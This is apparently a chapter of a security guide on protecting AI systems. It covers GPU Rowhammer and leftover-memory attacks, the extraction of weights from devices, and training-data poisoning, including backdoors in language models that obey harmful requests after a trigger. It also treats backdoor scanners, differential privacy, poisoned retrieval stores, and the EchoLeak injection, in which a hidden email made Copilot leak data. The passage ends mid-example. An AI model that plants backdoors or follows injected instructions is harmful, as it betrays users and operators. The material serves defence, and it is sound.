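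The attacker could not directly choose a victim's weight. Lin and colleagues relied on a memory manager that immediately gives freed memory to the next program that requests it. A manager that delays reuse or assigns memory at random would make the attack harder but would use more memory.

#### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory, or ECC, stores extra check bits with the data. On the A6000, one check byte protects every 16 bytes. The GPU can repair one changed bit in those 16 bytes and detect but not repair two. Three changed bits can look like a single error in a different place. The GPU then changes the wrong bit and continues with corrupted data.

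Turning on ECC stopped GPUHammer. In tests by Lin and colleagues, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10%. It takes up about 6.5% of the A6000's memory, roughly 3 gigabytes. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that NVIDIA advised customers to make sure ECC was on. Some newer GPUs correct errors automatically inside the memory chips.

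*GPUBreach* (2026) found two cloud companies that had not followed the advice and rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. The paper also showed that attackers can not only ruin a model but also alter the tables that record which GPU memory belongs to whom, gain access to all of that memory, and then take over the whole machine.

#### GPUThor

In August 2026 the protection from ECC failed too. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a much more intense form of the attack. They compared the number of changed bits on the A6000 with ECC off:

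| Attack | Changed bits per gigabyte | Most serious result shown | With ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Ruined accuracy | ECC stops it |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Control of the host | ECC stops it |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Control of the host | Crashes the GPU, and can still give control of the host |

With so many errors, two or three sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes. When the researchers turned ECC on and tested four sections of the A6000's memory, they recorded 94 errors that ECC could detect but not repair, and one that it repaired wrongly without warning. An unrepairable error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. The researchers could cause about one such error an hour, and estimated that a cloud server under attack would be unavailable 23% of the time. Within 18 hours the card had marked itself as defective, which entitles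 its owner to a replacement.

Lin and colleagues also took over the host computer. Preparing the attack took about four days, and carrying it out took less than two minutes. Turning on the IOMMU, a part of the computer that limits which areas of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach, blocks most but not all of the routes they found. The 26 exploitable errors of the detectable kind allowed a takeover only with the IOMMU off, but the single exploitable silent error allowed one even with it on.

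The researchers tested the takeover with ECC enabled only on the A6000, because they had rented the other three models of card from a cloud provider that did not let them turn ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) slightly overstates the result when it says the takeover works on all four models with ECC enabled.

OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), written for institutions that share computers for research, passes on NVIDIA's current advice to turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares a GPU. It warns that a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem. Monitoring also has gaps. Lin and colleagues found that the counter of repaired errors largely stops after a few thousand, and that the GPU records a silent error as a successful repair.

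The researchers found no changed bits on the newer cards they tested with the same memory type as the A6000, or on those with HBM, the memory in most data-centre GPUs for large models. This is good news for large AI services, but it does not prove that those GPUs are immune. Many of them use error correction of similar strength, so a future attack that produced three errors close together could get past it. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error correction, or memory that counts how often each row is accessed and refreshes neighbouring rows before their bits change, but owners cannot add either to existing cards. The Next Web reports that the attack code will become public on 15 November 2026.

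### Data left in GPU memory

Sharing a GPU can also expose data without changing it. In January 2024 Sorensen and Khlaaf, of the security company Trail of Bits, disclosed a flaw they called LeftoverLocals. A GPU has a small, fast area called local memory, where a program keeps intermediate results. Certain GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear this area between programs, so a program could read what the previous one had left there, even if the two belonged to different users.

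On one AMD card, each run of a GPU program leaked about 5.5 megabytes. A language model runs many such programs for a single answer, so a model with 7 billion parameters leaked about 181 megabytes per question. An attacker with an account on the same machine could use the leaked data to reconstruct the answer quite accurately. The researchers did not find the flaw on GPUs from NVIDIA, Intel or Arm.

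The remedy is to erase local memory between programs. The manufacturers released or prepared updates, and developers could also make each GPU program overwrite its local memory before it ends. AMD planned its protection as an optional mode because clearing the memory reduces speed somewhat. Updates did not reach every device at once. Apple, for example, had fixed its newest chips, but the researchers could still read leftover data on a MacBook Air with an M2 processor.

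### Dividing a GPU between customers

Clearing a GPU's memory helps only when one customer finishes using the GPU before the next starts. Many cloud companies let customers take turns several times a second, and each customer's data stays in the GPU's main memory between turns. The software keeps the customers' programs apart, but their data may occupy neighbouring rows of the same memory chip, an arrangement that GPUHammer exploited.

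NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) lets an operator divide a supported card, such as the A100 or H100, into up to seven hardware partitions, each with its own processing units and share of the memory. Lin and colleagues explain in the GPUHammer paper that MIG divides memory along separate channels, so two customers' data never share a section of a chip. This prevents the attack on a neighbour's model. They say NVIDIA's confidential mode also prevents the attack, because it gives the whole GPU to a single customer. They left other attacks on both arrangements for later research.

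The A6000 does not support MIG, so an operator who rents out these cards has to give each customer a whole card to get the same separation. If the insurer's small model needs only 12 of the card's 48 gigabytes, the insurer pays for four times the memory it uses. The Next Web observes that the advice not to share cards conflicts with the business of companies that sell GPU time by the hour.

A customer who has a whole GPU to themselves can still endanger the host, since the GPUThor takeover begins with a program that has no special privileges. An operator who lets an agent write and run GPU programs should therefore treat the GPU as part of the sandbox's boundary and run those programs on a machine that holds nothing else of value.

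### Models on a user's own device

Guards protect a model in a data centre, but when a model runs on a phone, a laptop or a car's computer, the user physically controls the device and may be the attacker. The user can open the device, work on it for as long as they like, and buy another if it breaks.

Encryption helps less on a device the user owns, because the device must hold or receive the key to decrypt the weights and use them. *FlexServe*, the phone design mentioned earlier, can keep weights from a hostile kernel, but an owner with the right equipment can probe the memory or the connection to an accelerator. The attacks of 2025 showed that such equipment can cost less than the phone. A check that the processor is in a guarded building would fail, because the device is in its owner's home.

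If a developer ships the same weights to a million phones, anybody who extracts them from one phone has the model that runs on all of them. The developer can stop sending keys to a suspicious server in a data centre, but it cannot take back weights that somebody has already copied from a device.

Running a model on the user's device often protects the user's own data better than running it in the cloud. A prompt that never leaves the phone is not exposed to a cloud administrator, another customer on the same GPU or a forged attestation report. A developer can therefore put a small model on the device, accept that someone may copy it, and keep a more valuable one on its servers.

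The insurer could put the model that describes damage in photographs on its assessors' tablets, because a competitor who copied it from a stolen tablet would gain little. It would keep the model that detects fraudulent claims on a protected server, because a fraudster with a copy could try thousands of false claims on their own computer until one passed.

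## Protecting training data against tampering and leakage

Encrypted memory and attestation help protect a model's weights from outsiders, but the weights come from training data that many people may have handled. Someone who changes that data can change the model's behaviour without access to the machine that runs it. The finished model can also leak the data by reproducing parts of it in output that outsiders can see.

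### From collection to training

Suppose the insurer wants a model that drafts letters to customers. It takes a model that the developer trained on web pages and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on a smaller set of old claim letters, some of them from an outside supplier. People can alter the data at every stage.

| Stage | Who can alter the data | Main control | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
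| Collection | Owners of web pages, Wikipedia editors, the supplier | Hashes stored when somebody first collects the data | Data that was already bad |
| Storage | Intruders, employees who can write to the store | Access control and a signed record of changes | Harmful changes by authorised people |
| Filtering | Anyone who can edit the filter or the labels | Review of changes, new hashes for the output | Poison that resembles ordinary text |
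| Training | Anyone who controls the training program or its list of files | A check of all hashes before the run | Poison from the earlier stages |

An operator may keep collecting training data after the model goes into service. If the insurer retrains the model on customers' corrections, every customer can add to the training data. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance written with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, therefore recommends that operators protect user feedback as carefully as the original training data.

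### Web addresses whose content changes

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses where the images can be found. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses with captions. Each team that uses the list downloads the images itself, because they would fill several hundred terabytes and distributing copies could raise copyright and privacy problems.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker can exploit the delay between listing an image's web address in a dataset and downloading the image. When a website's domain name lapses, an attacker can buy it and put new pictures at the listed addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's pictures with the original captions. For $60, the researchers could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. COYO-700M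 was vulnerable on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken almost a year and some domains had already lapsed.

To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six lapsed domains for each one and recorded the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of the tests. The researchers looked for signs that anyone had already used the attack and found none.

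### Stored hashes and harmless edits

The makers of a dataset can prevent this attack by storing the SHA-256 hash of each image next to its address. The download program then discards any file whose hash doesn't match. After the researchers' warning, the maintainers of six datasets published such hashes, and the researchers gave img2dataset, the most widely used download program, an option to check them. The hashes protect only people who check them, and most of the programs people used to download two older datasets of faces ignored the hashes those datasets already had.

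A website may also shrink a picture, crop it or replace it with a sharper version, and each edit changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of a dataset of 3.3 million images with what the same addresses returned in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online, although the researchers had found no attack on that dataset.

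A perceptual hash stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, so checking perceptual hashes would keep most of those images. But attackers can construct a harmful picture that has the same perceptual hash as the original. The reliable alternative is to keep a copy of the data. An insurer can easily do this with its own letters, but storing a copy of five billion images is expensive.

Nobody has a trusted original to compare with a general crawl of the web. The NSA suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. This rule also discards everything that appears on only one site, including much of the web's original material.

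### Edits just before a snapshot

Hashes also fail when the data is already bad when somebody computes them. Wikipedia asks developers to download periodic snapshots instead of crawling its live pages. Carlini and colleagues found that the English snapshots started on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a fixed order, which let the researchers predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could make a harmful edit shortly before then. Even if editors removed it within the hour, the snapshot would still contain it, and the snapshot's hash would be correct.

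The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way. They ignored Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing, so a real attacker would probably manage less. Wikipedia could process articles in random order over 24 hours to make the timing unpredictable, which would protect about 89.5% of them if the attacker did not keep restoring the edits. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections from that day. Editors undo about 50% of harmful edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Neither method catches a subtle edit that human readers consider correct.

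### How 250 documents can poison a model

These attacks let someone control a small part of a dataset, and developers used to hope that a large amount of clean data would dilute it. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions published evidence against this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all those of the two largest sizes, received about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter, so the larger models in this half also received more clean text. The remaining models were all of the two smallest sizes and received either half or double that number of tokens per parameter.

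The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers were trying to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

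The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train the smallest model.

The pattern also appeared with other behaviours. The researchers taught one model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and fine-tuned another to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. In the fine-tuning tests, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success.

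The study does not show that 250 web pages can take over a commercial assistant. The researchers chose gibberish output partly because they could measure it during the first stage of training, and they don't know whether a more complicated behaviour, such as leaking files only in certain situations, would need more documents. They placed the documents directly in the training set, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's crawler and filters. They also tested no model with more than 13 billion parameters.

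Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites their study as evidence that the backdoors survive, but Souly and colleagues explicitly leave the question open. In their experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

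### Why a percentage limit gives little protection

A fixed limit on the percentage of poisoned tokens gives weaker protection as the dataset grows. If a developer accepts any dataset in which at most 0.001% of the tokens are poisoned, the smallest model in the study could be trained on 120,000 poisoned tokens, or about 71 documents, which is fewer than the 100 that failed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the same limit allows 2.6 million poisoned tokens, or about 1,550 documents, which is six times the number that worked.

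A limit on the number of poisoned documents would fit the evidence better, but the developer can't count documents it can't recognise. It can more easily limit how many documents it takes from any one source. An attacker would then have to spread the poison over many websites or accounts, which is harder but still possible.

The results also cast doubt on one recommendation in the joint guidance, which came out five months before the study. If the poisoned examples are few, the agencies advise developers to add enough clean data to outnumber them, so that the model "forgets" them. In these experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough despite vast amounts of clean data. There is better evidence for training on clean data after the model has seen the last poisoned document, but the developer would need to know which data is clean.

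### Provenance records and access control

A provenance record shows where each piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. NSA recommends a signed ledger to which people can add entries but in which nobody can secretly change old ones. For the insurer's letters, it could work like this:

1. When a letter arrives, the insurer records its source, the date and its hash, and signs the entry.
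2. An employee who corrects a label adds a new version and signs it. The old version stays in the ledger.
3. Before each training run, the training program checks the ledger's certificate and the hashes of the letters.
4. If a check fails, the program stops the run and the insurer looks for the change.

The ledger would not have stopped the earlier attack with the phrase "as discussed with the garage on Tuesday", because the letters already contained the phrase when the supplier delivered them. But once somebody discovered the phrase, the insurer could use the ledger to find every letter from that supplier and every model trained on them, and retrain those models without the suspect letters. Without a ledger, it might have to discard the whole collection.

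Access control limits who can change the training data. The supplier's account needs permission to add letters, but not to edit letters from others. The filtering program can read the raw letters and write its results to a separate folder, and the training program only needs to read that folder. An intruder who takes over the training program then cannot rewrite the letters for the next run. Access control does not stop a dishonest supplier from adding harmful letters.

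A record that keeps everything can conflict with a customer's request to delete their data. The agencies accept that operators may have to delete old material. The insurer could delete the letter but keep a ledger entry showing that it existed and which models trained on it.

The guidance also suggests requiring suppliers of data and models to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. The certificate lets the buyer hold the supplier responsible, but it doesn't cover poisoned data that nobody has found.

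### Filtering out poisoned examples

Poisoned documents are so rare that even an accurate filter would flag far more clean documents than poisoned ones. If the documents in the 260-billion-token dataset averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be about 260 million of them. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of clean documents would flag 2.6 million, or more than 10,000 for each of the 250 poisoned ones. Nobody could review them all by hand, so the developer would have to discard them unread.

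Filters work best against poisoned data that looks unusual. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested scanners on prompts containing triggers for a model that handles both text and images. A gibberish detector flagged 70% of prompts in which the attacker had replaced letters with similar-looking characters from other alphabets, but only 4 to 6% of prompts in which the trigger was an ordinary inserted word.

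*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as a judge on poisoned question-and-answer pairs. Most configurations found none of the poisoned pairs. The best reached an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means finding every poisoned example with no false alarms. The attacker had written normal, relevant answers, so little in any individual example marked it as poisoned.

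*Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoning can survive even filters that look at many examples together, which might reveal more than looking at each one separately. It also tests versions of the filters that have information a real defender would rarely have. In one version, the judge receives a full description of the attack, including its target and some examples.

A filter can also remove nearly all the poisoned data and still fail. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes a filter that groups similar recordings to protect a system that recognises spoken commands. In most scenarios it removed over 98% of the poisoned recordings, and it never removed more than 8% of the clean data. But a few dozen remaining poisoned recordings were enough to sharply raise the attack's success rate. In one series of tests, removing 99% of the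 poisoned recordings left 54. The system's accuracy on normal commands stayed at about 95%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

*TraceGuard* (2026) explains that better filters for poisoned data may soon become less effective, because once defenders treat a feature as suspicious, attackers can create poisoned data without it. The paper therefore proposes looking for patterns that the attack needs to work, since hiding them also weakens the attack. It also recommends deciding separately for each dataset how much to remove, because the defender doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned.

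Filtering still makes sense as a first step because it takes few resources and removes crude attacks and a lot of poor-quality text. The joint guidance, however, describes filtering at web scale as a best-effort task for which nobody can yet prescribe precise methods.

### Testing a finished model for backdoors

If poisoned data gets into training, the developer can still look for its effects in the trained model. Ordinary tests rarely find them, because nobody can try every possible trigger phrase. Some scanners therefore try to extract the trigger from the model.

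Models tend to memorise poisoned training examples, and Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner relies on this. It has the suspect model generate text freely, then searches the text for fragments that could trigger a backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The tests covered models with up to 14 billion parameters, so they don't show that it would work on much larger ones.

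A scanner that searches for a trigger phrase can also miss poison that doesn't use one. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran a publicly released trigger scanner on 18 models whose poison affected a whole type of task, such as writing verse. The scanner flagged none of them and gave them a slightly lower median suspicion score than clean models. But the text it extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the biased content, so a person who knew what to look for might have noticed them.

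*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found a related weakness with a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one came close to the subject, and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to trigger the backdoor.

A different approach is to examine the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used such a test on two small models and correctly identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. But the test identified none of 16 when the attacker adapted the training to avoid the parts of the model that it examines. In eight of these 16 models, the attacker had filled the examined parts with random noise, and the backdoor still worked every time. A developer who keeps such a test secret may catch more attackers, but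 outsiders then can't check how good it is.

Some older methods for detecting poisoned models need a clean version of the same model, or matching sets of clean and poisoned data, but somebody who downloads a suspicious model usually has neither. *ToxScreen* (2026) offers a set of poisoned models for testing scanners without these resources. Some of these models also became less truthful or easier to talk into breaking their rules, so an unexpected change in tests of either behavior could justify a closer look.

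Defenders can also look for backdoors while the model is running. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes experiments in which simple classifiers detected almost perfectly, from a model's internal activity, when a backdoor was about to act, without any information about the trigger. The researchers had planted those backdoors themselves, so the result may not apply to backdoors that an attacker has designed to avoid detection.

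### Leaving data out and removing duplicates

Attackers can also use poisoning to steal data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* studies an attacker who contributes poisoned examples so that the finished model reveals proprietary data from the same training set. Even without poisoning, a language model can memorise a passage and reproduce it when a user types its beginning.

The simplest protection is to leave sensitive data out of the training set, because a model can't memorise data it wasn't trained on. The insurer's model can learn how a polite letter explains a refusal from letters that leave out customers' bank details. The insurer can replace names, addresses and policy numbers with invented ones before training and supply the real ones when the model writes a letter, but it then has to control what the running model can read.

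A letter can still identify its author after the names in it are replaced. For example, anyone who knows the author would recognize who wrote a letter about a flood that damaged a lighthouse and a collection of 300 accordions. The insurer could leave such letters out of the training data, but the model would then learn less about unusual claims. The insurer has to decide before training, because deleting a letter from the store afterwards does not undo its effect on the model's weights.

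Removing duplicates helps prevent leakage because models memorise repeated text more easily. Exact copies have the same hash, so a program can find them quickly. Near-copies, such as the same complaint with a new date, need slower methods that compare the wording. NSA recommends removing both kinds, also because duplicates can make a model less accurate on new cases. Deduplication does little against a careful poisoner. The 250 documents in the October 2025 study each contained different random text, so a search for exact copies would have kept them all.

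### What differential privacy guarantees

Filters can miss sensitive data, including data that the people who wrote their rules overlooked. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model, whether or not anyone has recognised the record as sensitive.

Imagine that the insurer trains a model twice, once with a particular customer's letter and once without it. Training involves chance, so each version could produce many different models. Differential privacy requires that, for every possible set of results,

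probability with the letter ≤ e^ε × probability without the letter + δ

and that the same holds with the two versions exchanged. Epsilon (ε) limits how much the letter can change the odds, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. At ε = 0 the factor is 1, and at ε = 2 it is about 7.4. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance, which developers set close to zero.

Suppose that training without the letter has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that completes the customer's sentence about an illness. With ε = 2, including the letter can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million, plus δ. If an attacker initially thinks the letter is equally likely to have been in the training set or not, and δ is negligible, studying the model can raise their confidence that it was included to at most about 88%. So ε = 2 still allows the model to reveal a lot about whether the letter was included.

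### How private training works

Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. Private training works as follows:

1. The program selects a random batch and calculates a separate change for each example.
2. It clips each change, which means shrinking it if it exceeds a fixed size. With a limit of 1, a change of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
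3. It adds the clipped changes together and adds random noise, so that nobody can tell from the result whether one particular example was in the batch.
4. It updates the weights and repeats the process with a new batch.
5. A separate calculation adds up the privacy loss over all batches and gives the final ε and δ.

Larger batches help because the useful changes add up while the noise that hides a single example stays the same size. Google used batches of about 518,000 examples on 2,048 chips to train VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

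The guarantee applies to each sequence rather than to each person. Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy of a sequence counts as a separate record. For seven identical sequences, the worst-case ε is 7 × 2 = 14, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 1.2 million. In the example of the customer's illness, the guarantee would then rule out nothing. Private training therefore protects data better after deduplication, and an insurer with many letters from one customer should treat them all as one record.

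The same arithmetic applies to poisoning. Limiting each example's influence might make an attack harder, but the formal guarantee for a group of 250 documents is far too weak to rule out a backdoor.

### What private training costs

Google tested about a million samples of training text by giving VaultGemma 50 tokens from each and checking whether it produced the next 50. It found no memorised passages, whereas all the earlier Gemma models without private training had memorised some. Private training also made the model less capable.

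Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured another drawback of differential privacy in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They had models write encyclopedia articles and used an automatic checker to estimate the percentage of correct claims. The table combines their results with Google's, and higher numbers are better.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 (2019), not private |
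|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct claims in science articles | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Correct claims in AI articles | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Gemma 3 also had newer training methods than VaultGemma, which explains part of the gap between them. But Ramesh and colleagues found similar gaps in factual accuracy with Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but is twice as large.

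When the private models in these tests couldn't learn a rare fact, they often made up a false one instead of leaving the fact out. The researchers found that private fine-tuning spreads a model's predictions over more possible next words, which makes wrong words more likely.

They also taught invented facts to GPT-2, a small model, and varied how often each fact appeared. With ε = 30, the model learned a fact only when it appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data, or 900 times in total. With ε = 13 or less, it didn't learn any of the facts even at that rate. Fewer repetitions may be enough with larger models and datasets, but private training is supposed to keep a model from learning a fact that appears in only one customer's letter.

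The insurer could use private training only for fine-tuning on its own letters. In tests on a six-billion-parameter model, Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage the model's existing knowledge. The earlier training data would remain unprotected, which may be acceptable to the insurer if its customers' letters were never on the web, but *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model "private" can give a false sense of security. The model could learn the style of the letters, but probably not the terms of a rarely sold policy.

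## Controlling the data a running model can read

A model can look up the terms of a rarely sold insurance policy when somebody asks, so it doesn't need to memorise them. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It keeps private documents out of the weights, so the operator can correct or delete a document without retraining the model. But anything the model reads can appear in its answer or change what it does next.

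### How a model searches documents

Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples connects its assistant to policy documents, personnel files and customers' emails.

1. A program splits each document into passages of a few hundred words.
2. A small model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar subjects get similar lists. The program stores the passages and their embeddings in an index.
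3. An employee asks whether the boat policy covers storm damage. The program converts the question into an embedding too, and retrieves the five passages whose embeddings are most similar.
4. The program adds those passages to the prompt, and the model uses them to write an answer.

None of these steps checks who is asking, so confidential information can leak without an attacker. If an employee asks about planned redundancies and the index contains a confidential memo on the subject, the program retrieves the memo and the model summarises it.

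The last step also puts strangers' text into the prompt, so a customer can hide malicious instructions for the model in an email without using the assistant. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

### Poisoned document stores

Planted text can do harm even if it contains no instructions, because it can give the model false information. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes an attack in which the attacker picks a question and a false answer, then writes passages that closely match the question and support the answer. In one test, the researchers added five such passages per question to a store of 2,681,468 clean texts, without access to the search model's parameters. The assistant gave the false answer to 97% of the target questions.

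A large store of clean texts offers little protection against planted ones because the model reads only the few passages that the search returns. If the search returns five passages and the attacker's five match the question best, the model reads none of the millions of clean texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks.

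The attack changes only the answers to questions the attacker has chosen, and the attacker must be able to add text to the store. At the insurer, anyone can add to the email archive by sending an email, but only a few employees can edit the policy documents.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 the research group Aim Labs found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the flaw to Copilot putting emails from outside the company into the same prompt as internal documents. An attacker only had to send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering a question, the instructions could make it put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software then contacted that address without the employee clicking anything, which sent the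 details to the attacker.

Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions missed the email because the text read like an ordinary request to a colleague. Filters on links and permitted websites also had gaps. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. The company said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. Copilot now also removes some kinds of links and images from external content.

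*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. That attack also began with a malicious email and put private data in a link, but the user had to click the link. The fix blocked one way of sending data out but left the underlying problem, which was that Copilot read outsiders' text and confidential files together.

### Controls on the document store

#### Permissions before retrieval

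The operator can store a list of permitted readers with every passage in the index. The search program takes the employee's identity from their login and searches only the passages that employee may read. A confidential memo that the employee may not read therefore never reaches the prompt. Instructing the model to keep the memo secret is much weaker, because the memo is still in the prompt and a cleverly worded question may get the model to reveal it.

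The program could also search everything first and remove forbidden passages afterwards. This is easier to add to an existing index, but if the search returns only the five best matches and all five are forbidden, the employee sees nothing, even when they are allowed to read the sixth.

Permissions also change. If an employee leaves the personnel department on Monday and the index updates its permission lists on Sundays, the employee can search personnel files for another six days. Checking the original document's permissions at every search prevents this but slows the search.

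An answer that draws on several documents needs its own list of readers. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme in which only people who may read all the sources may read the result. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, the assistant may send a summary of both only to Ben and Carla.

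These checks would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was entitled to read everything that Copilot retrieved.

#### Separate indexes

One wrong entry in a document's list of permitted readers can expose the document. The insurer can reduce this risk by keeping personnel files in an index that the customer assistant's account cannot open.

Separating documents by who can write them also helps. If the assistant answers questions about cover from an index that contains only policy documents, a planted email cannot change those answers. But some questions require both policy documents and emails. To answer "Does the policy cover the damage in this customer's email?", the assistant has to read the email, so any text an attacker planted in it enters the prompt.

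#### Source labels

The program can put markers around outside text and tell the model to treat everything between them as information only. Reddy and Gujral recommend this, but the model may still follow an instruction between the markers.

Labels are more reliable when ordinary software uses them. The insurer's program can show the employee which documents an answer came from, which makes it easier to notice when a strange claim about cover rests on one customer's email. The program should produce this list instead of asking the model for it, because a document can instruct the model not to mention that document, as the EchoLeak email did with Copilot.

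#### Short-lived memory

Many assistants save notes between sessions. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction in such a note is loaded again every time the agent starts, long after the email it came from has gone. An operator can delete the notes after each task or keep only simple settings, such as the user's preferred language, but users then have to repeat background information. An insurer that wants to keep more can store each note with its source and treat notes from customers' letters as cautiously as the letters themselves.

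#### Protected logs

A log of complete prompts contains a copy of every passage the model has read. If all the insurer's engineers can search that log, they can read the personnel files without passing a permission check. The log therefore needs access rules at least as strict as those for the documents, and a set deletion date. The agent should be able to add entries but not change them.

Logs of tool calls may not be enough to reveal an attack. Anthropic points out that when injected text causes an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. An investigator also needs to know which passages the model read before the call.

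Records of attacks can be dangerous. Anthropic's staff were discussing a working malicious prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat service, when someone noticed that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive string to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

The program around a model can distinguish the employee's question from the stranger's email. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains that the program joins both into one sequence of tokens before the model reads them. Labels such as "user" and "tool" are also tokens in that sequence. The model predicts its next token from all of them, and no fixed rule prevents words in the email from affecting which tool the model calls.

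Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection attack, a customer types a database command into a form, and the program pastes it into its own command. Developers can prevent this by sending the program's command and the customer's text separately, so that the database never executes the text. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it has to interpret the words of an email to summarise it.

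Developers can train a model to follow the user's instructions over those in a document, which makes prompt injection less likely to work. But some legitimate tasks require the model to follow instructions in a document. If an employee says "do the tasks on my to-do list", the list is both data and instructions.

### How CaMeL tracks data

Since the model can't keep the two apart, the software around it can record where each piece of data came from and refuse to pass some of it to certain tools. Researchers call this information-flow control. Each piece of data has labels that show, for example, whether its source is trusted and who may read it. Data derived from several pieces gets the strictest of their labels.

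This rule is very restrictive for an ordinary agent. Once the model has read one customer's email, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted, so the software has to block all further payments and outgoing messages.

In 2023, Willison proposed defending against prompt injection by splitting the work between two models. A privileged model plans the work and uses the tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. If the quarantined model looks up an email address in a letter, instructions hidden in the letter can still make it return the attacker's address. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, adds data tracking to deal with this.

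Suppose an employee asks the insurer's assistant to "email the customer our decision on the boat claim; the address is in his last letter".

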